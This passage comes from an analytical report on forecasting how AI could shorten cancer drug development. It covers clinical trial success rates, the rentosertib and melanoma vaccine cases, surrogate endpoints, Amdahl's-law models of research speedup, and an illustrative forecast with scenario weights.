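Requiring scientists to register their plans in advance seems to have had a larger effect. Codon describes a study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large US-funded heart trials before and after 2000, when researchers had to start declaring their main outcome beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of the 30 earlier trials reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat. Germany has run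 a similar registry for animal studies since 2019, but registration is voluntary.

Replication has received little funding. The Dutch research council set aside €3 million for it from 2016, enough for about two dozen projects, many of them outside laboratory biology. NIH now has a programme in which contract laboratories repeat work that NIH-funded scientists put forward. The programme could help good findings reach companies sooner, but scientists are unlikely to put forward results they doubt.

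Much more money is going into new data. In October 2026, a group that includes the research organisation Biohub, NIH and the US Department of Energy announced $1.8 billion for open biological data that AI models can use. According to *Biohub's Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), the Department of Energy will provide more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together provide $300 million. NIH is contributing existing datasets that cost more than $500 million, so the new money is probably at most $1.3 billion. At the cancer project's average cost, that would pay for 32,500 replications.

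Sharing new experimental data matters as much as producing more of it. A company's automated laboratory may record every failure, but the company has little reason to share that record with competitors, who would continue to see only the papers that report positive results.

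## Allowing for clinical trials

Automated laboratories may soon produce drug candidates faster than hospitals can test them in people. Trials will then limit how many AI-designed treatments reach patients and how soon.

### How many drugs get through

The trade group BIO followed 9,704 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and calculated what share moved on from each stage:

| Step | All drugs | Cancer drugs |
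|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0 percent | 48.8 percent |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9 percent | 24.6 percent |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8 percent | 47.7 percent |
| Application to approval | 90.6 percent | 92.0 percent |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9 percent | 5.3 percent |

Other estimates for cancer are lower still. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology* gives a success rate of 3.3 percent for 24,448 programmes between 2005 and 2018. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 4.7 percent for cancer, between 4.5 percent for respiratory drugs, the least successful area, and 19.1 percent for haematology, the most successful. A reasonable starting estimate for a typical new cancer drug entering Phase 1 is a 3 to 5 percent chance of success.

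Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works against the disease in people. Before then, a company with a drug against the overactive lung enzyme has evidence of benefit only from cells and mice. If the original finding was false, or true only in a dish, the company usually learns this in Phase 2. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the state of medical AI, cites a review that attributes 40 to 50 percent of failures to lack of effect and about 30 percent to toxicity. The two causes overlap, because some drugs would work at a dose that is too toxic to give.

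### Sooner, better or shorter

AI could get drugs into trials sooner, choose drugs that are more likely to work, or shorten the trials. A forecaster should estimate these gains separately, because they change different parts of the forecast.

There is already some evidence that AI gets drugs into trials sooner. ITIF cites a study in which 5 of 15 AI-assisted candidates reached trials in under four years, compared with the usual five to six. It also cites a projection that AI could cut the time and cost of discovery and preclinical work by 25 to 50 percent. Each drug would then reach trials roughly one to three years sooner, but its chance of working wouldn't change.

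Better candidates would increase the number of approvals without making any one drug arrive earlier. The gain depends on which failures AI prevents. If every drug passed Phase 1 and later success rates stayed the same, 15.1 percent of drugs would reach approval instead of 7.9 percent. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would raise the share slightly more, to 15.7 percent, but 42 percent of the drugs entering Phase 2 would still fail there.

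Shorter trials would also make drugs available sooner, and could save the most time because trials take up most of the development time. AI can help find patients and prepare documents, but shortening the wait for results requires either a drug with a larger effect or an outcome that can be measured earlier.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

The Boston Consulting Group analysis of AI-discovered drugs used very small samples. It counted 21 successes among the 24 molecules that had finished Phase 1, and 4 among the 10 that had finished Phase 2. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12 and 74 percent. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28.9 percent chance of succeeding in Phase 2, would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

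The health data analysis company IQVIA (2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years. It compared them with other programmes at companies of the same size, which is fairer than comparing them with the whole industry. However, "success" in Phase 1 usually means that the company went on to Phase 2, and a small company with one promising drug and impatient investors has a strong reason to continue.

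Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed early. For example, an ALS drug that Verge Genomics identified with AI did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Researchers also disagree about which drugs to count. DeepTech reports that the FDA has received more than 500 submissions involving AI since 2016, but some developers used it only to choose a dose or check manufacturing quality. AI can also design the molecule for a drug whose target biologists have known for decades. If that drug succeeds in Phase 2, its success is only weak evidence that AI can choose targets, the skill that would prevent most failures.

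A useful count would therefore include only drugs whose targets AI proposed. If AI doubled the usual Phase 2 success rate, about 20 completed trials would probably be enough to show it. If AI raised the rate only to 40 percent, showing the improvement would take about 140 trials, more than the 117 AI-assisted treatments that IntuitionLabs counted in human trials of any phase.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

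Rentosertib is probably the most advanced drug for which AI both proposed the target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

Insilico's software identified the enzyme TNIK as a target at the end of 2019 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing. Insilico says this early stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then found that people tolerated the drug.

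In the Phase 2a trial, doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The patients also kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

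This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each group had only about 18 patients. The plausible range for the average change was 11 to 186 millilitres with the drug and −116 to 76 with the placebo, so the ranges overlap. Sixteen patients left the trial early, and the published figure is for the best of the three schedules. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week Phase 2 trial with 103 patients, then failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

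The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would be between September 2029 and September 2030.

The company's plan fits only the later date. The company expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it in September 2030. An approval in September 2029 would come while the last patients were still taking the drug, unless recruitment went faster than planned.

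Recruitment is the longest step in this plan. Enrolling 320 patients in 26 months requires about 12 a month, or one every four months at each of the roughly 50 sites. Recruiting twice as fast would save 13 months. If Insilico's software had produced the molecule on the day it picked the target, that would have saved only 18 months of an almost 11-year project. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a candidate exists, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

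The BIO figures imply that about 52 percent of drugs that enter Phase 3 reach approval (0.578 × 0.906). Rentosertib's chances are probably somewhat lower, given that its Phase 2a trial was small and other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials.

### What machine learning did for the melanoma vaccine

Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, intismeran autogene, is further along. After surgeons remove a patient's melanoma, a laboratory sequences the tumour and compares it with the patient's healthy DNA to find mutations. Some mutations create altered pieces of protein, called neoantigens, that the immune system can learn to recognise. An algorithm predicts which neoantigens are most likely to provoke an immune response, and Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine that encodes up to 34 of them.

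AI also helps to schedule production (Holen, 2023, *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*), which matters because every patient needs a different vaccine. Each one takes about six weeks from sample to injection, according to *Merck and Moderna’s cancer vaccine is customized for each patient’s tumor* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

Merck and Moderna's cancer vaccine is good evidence that machine learning can be part of a successful cancer treatment, but not that today's AI agents can invent one. When the companies announced in August 2026 that the Phase 3 trial had succeeded, many people in Silicon Valley cited it as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. But the companies began working together in 2016, and Moderna (2017) announced in November 2017 that it had started giving patients the vaccine. (Transformer dates the start of Phase 1 to September 2022, which is almost five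 years too late.) The AI involved was a specialised prediction program, and the companies fixed its design before the trials so that it would not change during testing, as BioSpace's *AI Enables Individualized Cancer Vaccines* reports.

The trial compared the vaccine plus Keytruda, a drug that helps immune cells attack tumours, with Keytruda alone in 1,137 patients. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82.2 percent of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0 percent of those who received Keytruda alone. Doctors would therefore have to vaccinate about eight such patients to prevent one recurrence or death within two years.

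Nobody knows how much of this benefit came from the algorithm because, as DeepTech notes, no group received a vaccine with neoantigens chosen another way. A trial could measure the algorithm's contribution by giving some patients a vaccine with neoantigens picked by a simple rule. The result may also not carry over to other cancers, because the companies chose melanoma for its many mutations and its good response to Keytruda.

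| | Rentosertib | Melanoma vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Target identified or collaboration begun | End of 2019 | 2016 |
| First person treated | November 2021 | November 2017 |
| Phase 3 begins | September 2026 | July 2023 |
| Phase 3 result | December 2029 (planned) | August 2026 |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) | Not yet |

Rentosertib will have spent about eight years in clinical trials by the time of its Phase 3 result, and the vaccine spent almost nine. ITIF's average is 9.1 years, so neither treatment moved through trials much faster than usual.

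### Measuring something earlier than survival

An endpoint is the result that a trial measures. In cancer, the most important one is usually overall survival, or how long patients live. Deaths can take years to accumulate, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. Examples are whether a tumour shrinks, how long it takes to start growing again, and how long patients live after surgery without a recurrence.

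Surrogates can save a lot of time. Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cancer drug studies were 11 months shorter when they measured the time until a tumour grew instead of survival, and 19 months shorter when they measured tumour shrinkage. The saving is larger in early disease. The Phase 3 melanoma trial had a result on recurrence after a median follow-up of 24.6 months, while its survival data are still immature.

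Even after five years of follow-up in the vaccine's 157-patient Phase 2b trial, too few patients had died to tell whether the vaccine had saved lives. Merck (2026) reports that the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49 percent. The death rate was 53 percent lower in the vaccine group, but the plausible range was from 84 percent lower to 35 percent higher.

However, surrogates often fail to predict survival. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 that the FDA had based on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the drugs had been shown to extend life, 18 had failed to do so in trials, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown. In 2015, Prasad and colleagues also reviewed 65 published estimates of how well a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicted its effect on survival. The relationship was weak in just over half of them.

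In 2008, for example, the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth by more than five months in one trial. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. A drug can slow a tumour for a while without extending life if its side effects are serious or if the tumour then grows faster. Trials can also miss a real survival benefit, because patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their tumour starts growing.

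How far to trust a surrogate therefore depends on the disease and the treatment. Stefan Suciu and colleagues found in 2018 that, in older trials of interferon after melanoma surgery, the drug's effect on recurrence predicted its effect on survival well. That favours the vaccine, but doctors can now treat recurrences much more effectively, so preventing them may save fewer lives than it used to.

Surrogate endpoints bring forward the date of an approval but not the date when fewer people die. They also make a rise in approvals more likely to overstate the improvement in patients' lives.

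### The dispute over reform

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that regulators are not prepared for the drugs that AI will produce. He expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue", as Transformer quotes him. He wants regulators to give strong candidates a faster path to approval instead of treating them with "excessive skepticism".

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, agrees that trials are too slow but opposes this kind of reform. According to Transformer, Amodei wants fewer requirements for early trials, while Teslo wants more early trials and wants them to start faster. She points out that raising the odds that a drug works does not speed up proving it. To learn whether a drug helps patients live longer, doctors have to follow them long enough to find out.

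Teslo is right if AI mainly increases the share of drugs that work. Doubling the number of drugs that reduce the death rate by 20 percent wouldn't shorten the trial each one needs. But AI could also lead to drugs with larger effects, which are much easier to detect.

A standard formula gives the number of deaths that a trial must observe. For two equal groups, 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent threshold, it is:

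deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that half of the patients on standard treatment die within two years, and that all patients join the trial on the same day:

| Reduction in the death rate | Deaths needed | Wait with 1,000 patients | Wait with 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
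| 20 percent | 630 | 3.2 years | Too few patients |
| 50 percent | 65 | 3 months | 19 months |
| 80 percent | 12 | 3 weeks | 4 months |

So if a drug cuts the death rate by 80 percent, a small trial could show within months that it works, though the formula is only a rough guide when the number of deaths is very small. This is a strong point in Amodei's favour, and it has happened with imatinib. Researchers first gave the drug to leukaemia patients in June 1998. Nearly all patients on an adequate dose responded, and the FDA approved it in May 2001 without waiting for survival data.

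Large effects can still take years to detect when few patients die each year, as in early cancer. If 3 percent a year would die on standard treatment, a trial with 1,000 patients would need three years, instead of three months, to detect a halving of the death rate. Trials of drugs that prevent cancer have the same problem, and those drugs may be where AI could save the most lives.

Some treatments also need time to start working. In the melanoma trial, patients in the two groups had almost the same risk of recurrence or death for the first six months. During that time, patients were still receiving doses and their immune systems were still developing a response to the tumour. After that, the risk was 58 percent lower with the vaccine, a benefit that a trial stopped at six months would not have shown.

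Side effects and drug resistance can also take years to appear. If a drug has a very large effect, regulators could approve it early and require the company to keep following patients, as they already do in some cases. Since 1992, the FDA has had a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. In 2023 it gave the melanoma vaccine "breakthrough therapy" status, which offers companies closer guidance and can speed up review. The Phase 3 result still came more than three years later, mainly because the companies had to recruit more than 1,000 patients and wait for recurrences, rather than because regulators were sceptical.

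Teslo's proposal would help most where the published evidence is weakest. If a company could quickly give its enzyme blocker to 20 patients and sample their tumours, it would learn whether the drug reaches the tumour and blocks the enzyme there. It can't learn this reliably from cells and mice. Australia already lets many early trials begin after an ethics committee's review, without a full review by the national regulator. Faster early trials would expose bad targets sooner and leave more money for good ones, but they would not remove the wait in Phase 3.

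Amodei and Teslo both want better endpoints, which could shorten that wait even for drugs with moderate effects. In 2024, for example, advisers to the FDA voted unanimously to accept a sensitive test for remaining cancer cells as an early endpoint in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers had pooled data from many earlier trials to check that the test predicted how patients did later. AI may find other such measurements, but as Transformer notes, the data to train and check it must come from trials that run at today's pace.

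For drugs entering trials in the next few years, a forecaster should therefore assume roughly the usual trial lengths, minus some time saved by faster recruitment. The forecaster should also assign a small probability to a drug going from first patient to approval in about three years, as imatinib did. If AI designs drugs as well as Amodei expects, that probability should rise, and the evidence would appear first in early trials in advanced cancer, where very large effects show up within months.

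## Calculating the speedup and setting dates

Once a forecaster has estimates for the laboratory work and the trials, they can add up the stages and turn the total into dates. The arithmetic is easy, but the results often surprise people because a huge speedup in one stage may hardly change the total.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same rule applies to research. If the acceleration factor is how many times faster a task goes with AI than without it, then:

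overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − share of time) + share of time ÷ acceleration factor)

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman imagines a project in which reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. If AI makes both 100 times faster, they take 0.05 percent of the original project time, and the whole project takes 95.05 percent as long as before. Speeding up only those two steps could save at most 5 percent, even if AI did them instantly.

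The law also shows how soon further speed stops mattering. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives an example in which the accelerated stage takes 20 percent of the project's time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole project 1.235-fold, and making it even faster cannot raise the overall speedup above 1.25-fold.

### A model of one research project

Amdahl's law allows for only one accelerated stage. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a similar formula that can give each kind of work its own acceleration factor and sets aside the time that biology fixes:

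total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + incompressible time

They apply it to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. Thinking, analysis and writing take 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, of which 3 are incompressible. The table gives the project's length in months:

| | Laboratory work at today's speed | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
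| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If both kinds of work go twice as fast, the project takes 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months, a 1.8-fold speedup. At the highest factors it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and the three months of biology make up 83 percent of the project, up from 8 percent. Doubling both factors again would save only about nine days.

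The tenfold figure depends heavily on those three months. In a project with tumours in mice, AI might be unable to shorten nine of the twelve laboratory months. The same AI would then cut the project to 9.4 months, a speedup of less than fourfold.

### Where the acceleration factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications and found that the factors fell into two groups. They took the factor of 2 from the lower group, which was below 3, and consider it achievable with current systems. They took the factors of 100 and 25 from the upper group to represent much more capable future systems.

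The upper group for thinking contains only three results. One is PaperQA2's gene articles. In another, an agent analyzed gene activity in 5 minutes, a job for which two university facilities quote 10 to 12 hours. In the third, a system called BioResearcher finished a computer-only research project in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. None included a wet-lab experiment.

The laboratory figures mix measurements with projections. One automated protein-engineering project took six months, compared with 6 to 12 months by hand, a measured speedup of 1 to 2. Its developers thought better planning could raise this to 3 to 6, and continuous operation to 15 to 50. All three ranges are among the 20 factors. Another factor comes from a company that rents out automated laboratories, and the highest, 100, comes from a doctoral student's anecdote. A factor of about 40 comes from a robot that did 688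 chemistry experiments in eight days, running 16 samples in parallel. This factor measures the increase in experiments per day, not how much sooner each experiment finished.

The eight senior researchers in the survey each described a real project and judged whether AI could reach the highest factors in it. They had to imagine that everyone involved, including ethics committees and journals, had very powerful AI. Their projects had lasted 72 months on average:

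| Task | Average months | Thought the factor too high |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out experiments | 19.9 | 7 of 8 |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 3 of 8 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 3 of 8 |
| Writing the paper | 7.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 | 7 of 7 |
| Forming hypotheses | 3.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Gathering existing knowledge | 2.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 1 of 7 |

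Reading and hypothesis-making took about 9 percent of the time, so Blekhman's 5 percent is somewhat low, but his point holds. Even if AI did all the reading, planning, analysis and writing instantly, the projects in the table would go only twice as fast if experiments, ethics committees and journals took as long as they do now.

Some of the remaining time could in principle be shortened. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. The rest is waiting, which journals could shorten without AI. All eight researchers surveyed expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit on progress, and six called it major or crucial. These answers are only informed opinions from a small survey.

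### The sum for a cancer drug

The formula also works for a whole drug project. This example assumes 5.5 years of work before trials, the middle of ITIF's range, and 10.5 years for trials and approval. It also assumes that one of the 5.5 years cannot be sped up, because tumours have to grow in mice and safety studies have to run for their full length. The one-year figure is a guess, but raising it to two would add only 0.9 years to the accelerated totals below.

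| Assumption | Before trials | Trials and approval | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.5 years | 10.5 years | 16.0 years | – |
| Compressible work before trials 10 times faster | 1.45 years | 10.5 years | 12.0 years | 1.3 |
| The same, with trials and approval 20 percent shorter | 1.45 years | 8.4 years | 9.9 years | 1.6 |
| The same, with trials and approval halved | 1.45 years | 5.25 years | 6.7 years | 2.4 |

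The tenfold assumption cuts the time before trials by 74 percent. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a slightly smaller saving, up to 70 percent, as the most optimistic figure in a survey of 80 biopharma leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. The second row is therefore already a favourable case, and the project still takes twelve years.

Halving trial time is a bolder assumption. An analysis cited in Axios's report on OpenAI's lobbying puts the possible saving in the clinical phase at more than 20 percent, which is closer to the third row. According to OpenAI, trials have been getting longer, averaging 89.8 months in 2014–2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008–2013. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so even instant approval would now save less than a year.

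In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo quotes a still bolder assumption from Amodei, who suggested in an interview that trials might take one year. The total would then be about two and a half years, ignoring the time for approval. Almost all of the gap between 12 years and 2.5 comes from the trials, so better evidence on laboratory robots or literature agents can't close it.

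### More approvals are not faster approvals

Osteoporosis is Teslo's best example of how trials can stay slow even when drug candidates improve. Researchers have an unusually reliable rat model of the disease, and 83.7 percent of its Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. But a trial has to wait for enough patients to break a bone, so it typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people and follows them for three to five years. These trials don't attract investors despite their high success rate, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

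Success rates belong in a separate sum, which counts drugs instead of years:

approvals = projects started × share that reach trials × share of those that win approval

Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts the chance that a discovery project reaches trials at about 35 percent. At that rate, 700 of 2,000 cancer projects would reach trials, and if 5 percent of those succeeded, 35 drugs would be approved. If AI doubled that success rate to 10 percent, 70 drugs would be approved, but each would take as long to develop as before.

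Unreliable papers lower this number. Suppose 40 percent of the projects start from a sound finding, and all 35 approved drugs come from those 800 projects. If that share fell to 30 percent, about 26 drugs would be approved, and if choosing projects better raised it to 50 percent, about 44 would be. The real effect is probably smaller, because drugs sometimes work for reasons other than the one in the original paper.

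For patients with a particular cancer, though, a higher success rate can bring the first good drug sooner. If ten independent drugs for that cancer are in trials and each has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 65 percent. If all ten fail, the patients have to wait for the next group of drugs.

### What the model leaves out

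Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately modelled today's way of working, so their formula leaves out simulations that replace experiments and can be too pessimistic. If a simulation could replace the three months of biology, their 36-month project would take about 18 days with AI instead of 3.6 months. Cell models are still far from accurate enough for that, but the possibility means the speedup could exceed tenfold.

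Better choices could come sooner. One surveyed researcher had spent 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing, and doubted that an AI with only human-level judgement would have prevented it. An essay from the GoldLab Foundation argues that testing more drug candidates is little use if a company's tests are poor at predicting what happens in patients. In the statistical model behind this argument, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the results in patients by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. An AI that improved these predictions would add far more than the formula suggests, but the gain would appear as more approvals.

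Laboratories can also use speed to work on more problems at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes this as the standard reply to Amdahl's law. The reply, known as Gustafson's law, is that people with more computing power take on bigger workloads in the same time. Drug development is a discouraging precedent. According to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, the number of drugs in development has doubled but yearly approvals have not, and the US approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Formation Bio sells faster drug development, so it has an interest in blaming the trials, but the approval count is public.

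The formula also omits the effect of shorter trials on investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study estimating that each year cut from a cancer drug's path to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. The extra money would pay for more projects, but only after investors had seen trials get shorter.

In other respects the model is too optimistic. It relies on favourable cases and leaves out grant applications, which Blekhman says take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. If a 15-month wait came before the 36-month project, the highest factors would cut the total from 51 months to 18.6, a 2.7-fold speedup instead of a tenfold one. This calculation overstates the delay for laboratories that can use an existing grant while they apply for the next one.

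Forecasters can also easily mistake waiting for time that cannot be shortened. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. According to Blekhman, it did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Other laboratories could do the same. A day is long enough to see how a drug spreads through a mouse, but seeing whether it shrinks a tumour still takes several weeks.

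Reorganising laboratories takes time, and Blekhman expects science to repeat the history of office computers, which firms bought in large numbers years before productivity rose in the late 1990s. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck of testing ideas. A forecast therefore needs to estimate when most projects will work in the new way, which may be years after the first one does.

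### An illustrative forecast

The forecast below follows one generation of cancer drugs from the start of discovery to their effect on deaths. This is the first generation in which most new projects use much better AI agents. Every input is a judgement, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new projects use such agents from the start of | 2035 | 2030 | 2028 |
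| Acceleration factor for compressible work before trials | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Length of trials and approval | 10.5 years | 8.4 years | 5.25 years |
| Candidates entering trials, compared with today | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Success rate in trials, compared with today | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Yearly fall in the death rate once these drugs arrive | 2 percent | 4 percent | 8 percent |

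In the middle case, work before trials takes 4.5/4 + 1 = 2.1 years, so the typical drug reaches its first patient in early 2032. Adding 8.4 years gives approval in mid-2040. By then, 1.4 times as many candidates with 1.5 times the success rate produce 2.1 times as many approvals. The US death rate falls by 2 percent a year until 2040, as it does now, and by 4 percent a year after that, which takes it to half its 2024 level in about 2049. The same steps give the other two columns:

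| Outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical new cancer drug reaches its first patient within 3.5 years of the start of discovery | 2038 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Yearly approvals of new cancer treatments are at least double the 2021–2025 average | Not by 2050 | 2040 | 2034 |
| The US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, is half its 2024 level | 2058 | 2049 | 2040 |

In the low case, approvals rise by only half and the death rate follows its existing trend. The high case is extreme but conceivable, since the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half from 1996 to 1997, after effective drug combinations arrived. A fall that sudden is much less likely for cancer, because it is many diseases, and even a fall of 8 percent a year would be four times the recent pace.

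To get probabilities, a forecaster has to weight the cases. With 35 percent on low, 50 percent on middle and 15 percent on high, the earlier question of whether approvals will at least double in 2032–2036 gets about 15 percent, because only the high case reaches that level in time. At today's average pace, a drug approved by the end of 2036 must have entered trials by mid-2026, so most of the drugs that could count are already in patients and were designed without today's AI agents. Halving the death rate by 2036 should get 1 or 2 percent, because even the high case reaches that point about four years late. The question about cures should get less than 1 percent, because it depends on patients diagnosed in 2031, three years before the high case's first approvals.

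These probabilities are far below what Amodei's investor video implies. They are easier to reconcile with his essay, where he counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, that period would end between 2033 and 2038, only a few years before the death rate halves in the high case.

### What should change the forecast

The acceleration factor before trials, the number that companies advertise most, has little effect on the dates. Raising it from 4 to 10 in the middle case brings the doubling of approvals forward by about eight months. Cutting trials and approval to 5.25 years brings the doubling forward by more than three years, and each year of delay in adopting the agents pushes it back by a year. Whether approvals double at all depends on the success rate. If that rate rises 1.2-fold instead of 1.5-fold, approvals increase by only 68 percent. Anything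 that makes published findings more reliable, or helps agents pick the sound ones, affects the forecast through the success rate. For deaths, the rate of decline after the drugs arrive matters about as much as the length of the trials. If deaths fall by 3 percent a year instead of 4, the halving comes three years later.

Some of these inputs will show themselves early:

| Observation | When | What it would mean |
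|---|---|---|
| Several companies typically take less than 2.5 years from the start of discovery to the first patient | By 2030 | The low case becomes unlikely, though later dates move little |
| The average Phase 1 stage falls from 2.3 years to less than 1.8 | By 2030 | Trials are shortening at least as fast as in the middle case |
| Drugs with targets that AI proposed succeed in Phase 2 at twice the usual rate | About 2030 | The success rate belongs in the high case |
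| Most AI-designed drugs now in Phase 3 fail | 2028 to 2030 | Move weight to the low case |
| The FDA's average review time rises well above 9.9 months | Any year | Candidates are arriving faster than regulators can handle them |
| The US cancer death rate falls by more than 3 percent a year for three years | Any period | Treatment or prevention is beating the trend, with or without AI |

Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach Phase 3. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns of a possible backlog, because AI-generated candidates may soon outpace the regulatory system. It also says that even a sophisticated model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients. A forecaster should therefore ignore announcements of promising molecules.

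A forecaster can work out in advance how much each observation should change the weights. Suppose a Phase 1 average below 1.8 years has a 10 percent chance of appearing by 2030 in the low case, 60 percent in the middle case and 90 percent in the high case. Multiplying these chances by the cases' current weights of 35, 50 and 15 percent gives 3.5, 30 and 13.5, which add up to 47. If the observation appears, dividing each product by 47 gives new weights of about 7, 64 and 29 percent, so the high case's weight nearly doubles.

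### Common errors

- Treating the speed of a task as the speed of a project. The agent that analysed gene activity in 5 minutes was more than 100 times as fast as people. If the laboratory had waited four weeks for the sequencing data, the whole step would have shrunk by only a day or two.
- Multiplying the speedups of different stages. Work before trials that goes 10 times faster and trials that go twice as fast do not make a drug arrive 20 times sooner. In the cancer example the answer was 2.4.
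- Comparing with the wrong baseline. Against the usual 2.5 to 4 years, Insilico's 18 months from target to preclinical candidate was a speedup of between 1.7 and 2.7. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the same 18 months with 5 to 6 years and get more than 3, but ITIF's 5 to 6 years also cover the animal testing that comes after a company has picked its candidate.
- Counting one gain twice. If faster recruitment is the reason for assuming shorter trials, it can't also shorten them a second time as a separate item.
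- Leaving the start date out. "Within ten years" means 2036 if the clock starts now, and 2060 if it starts when the median LEAP expert expects artificial general intelligence.
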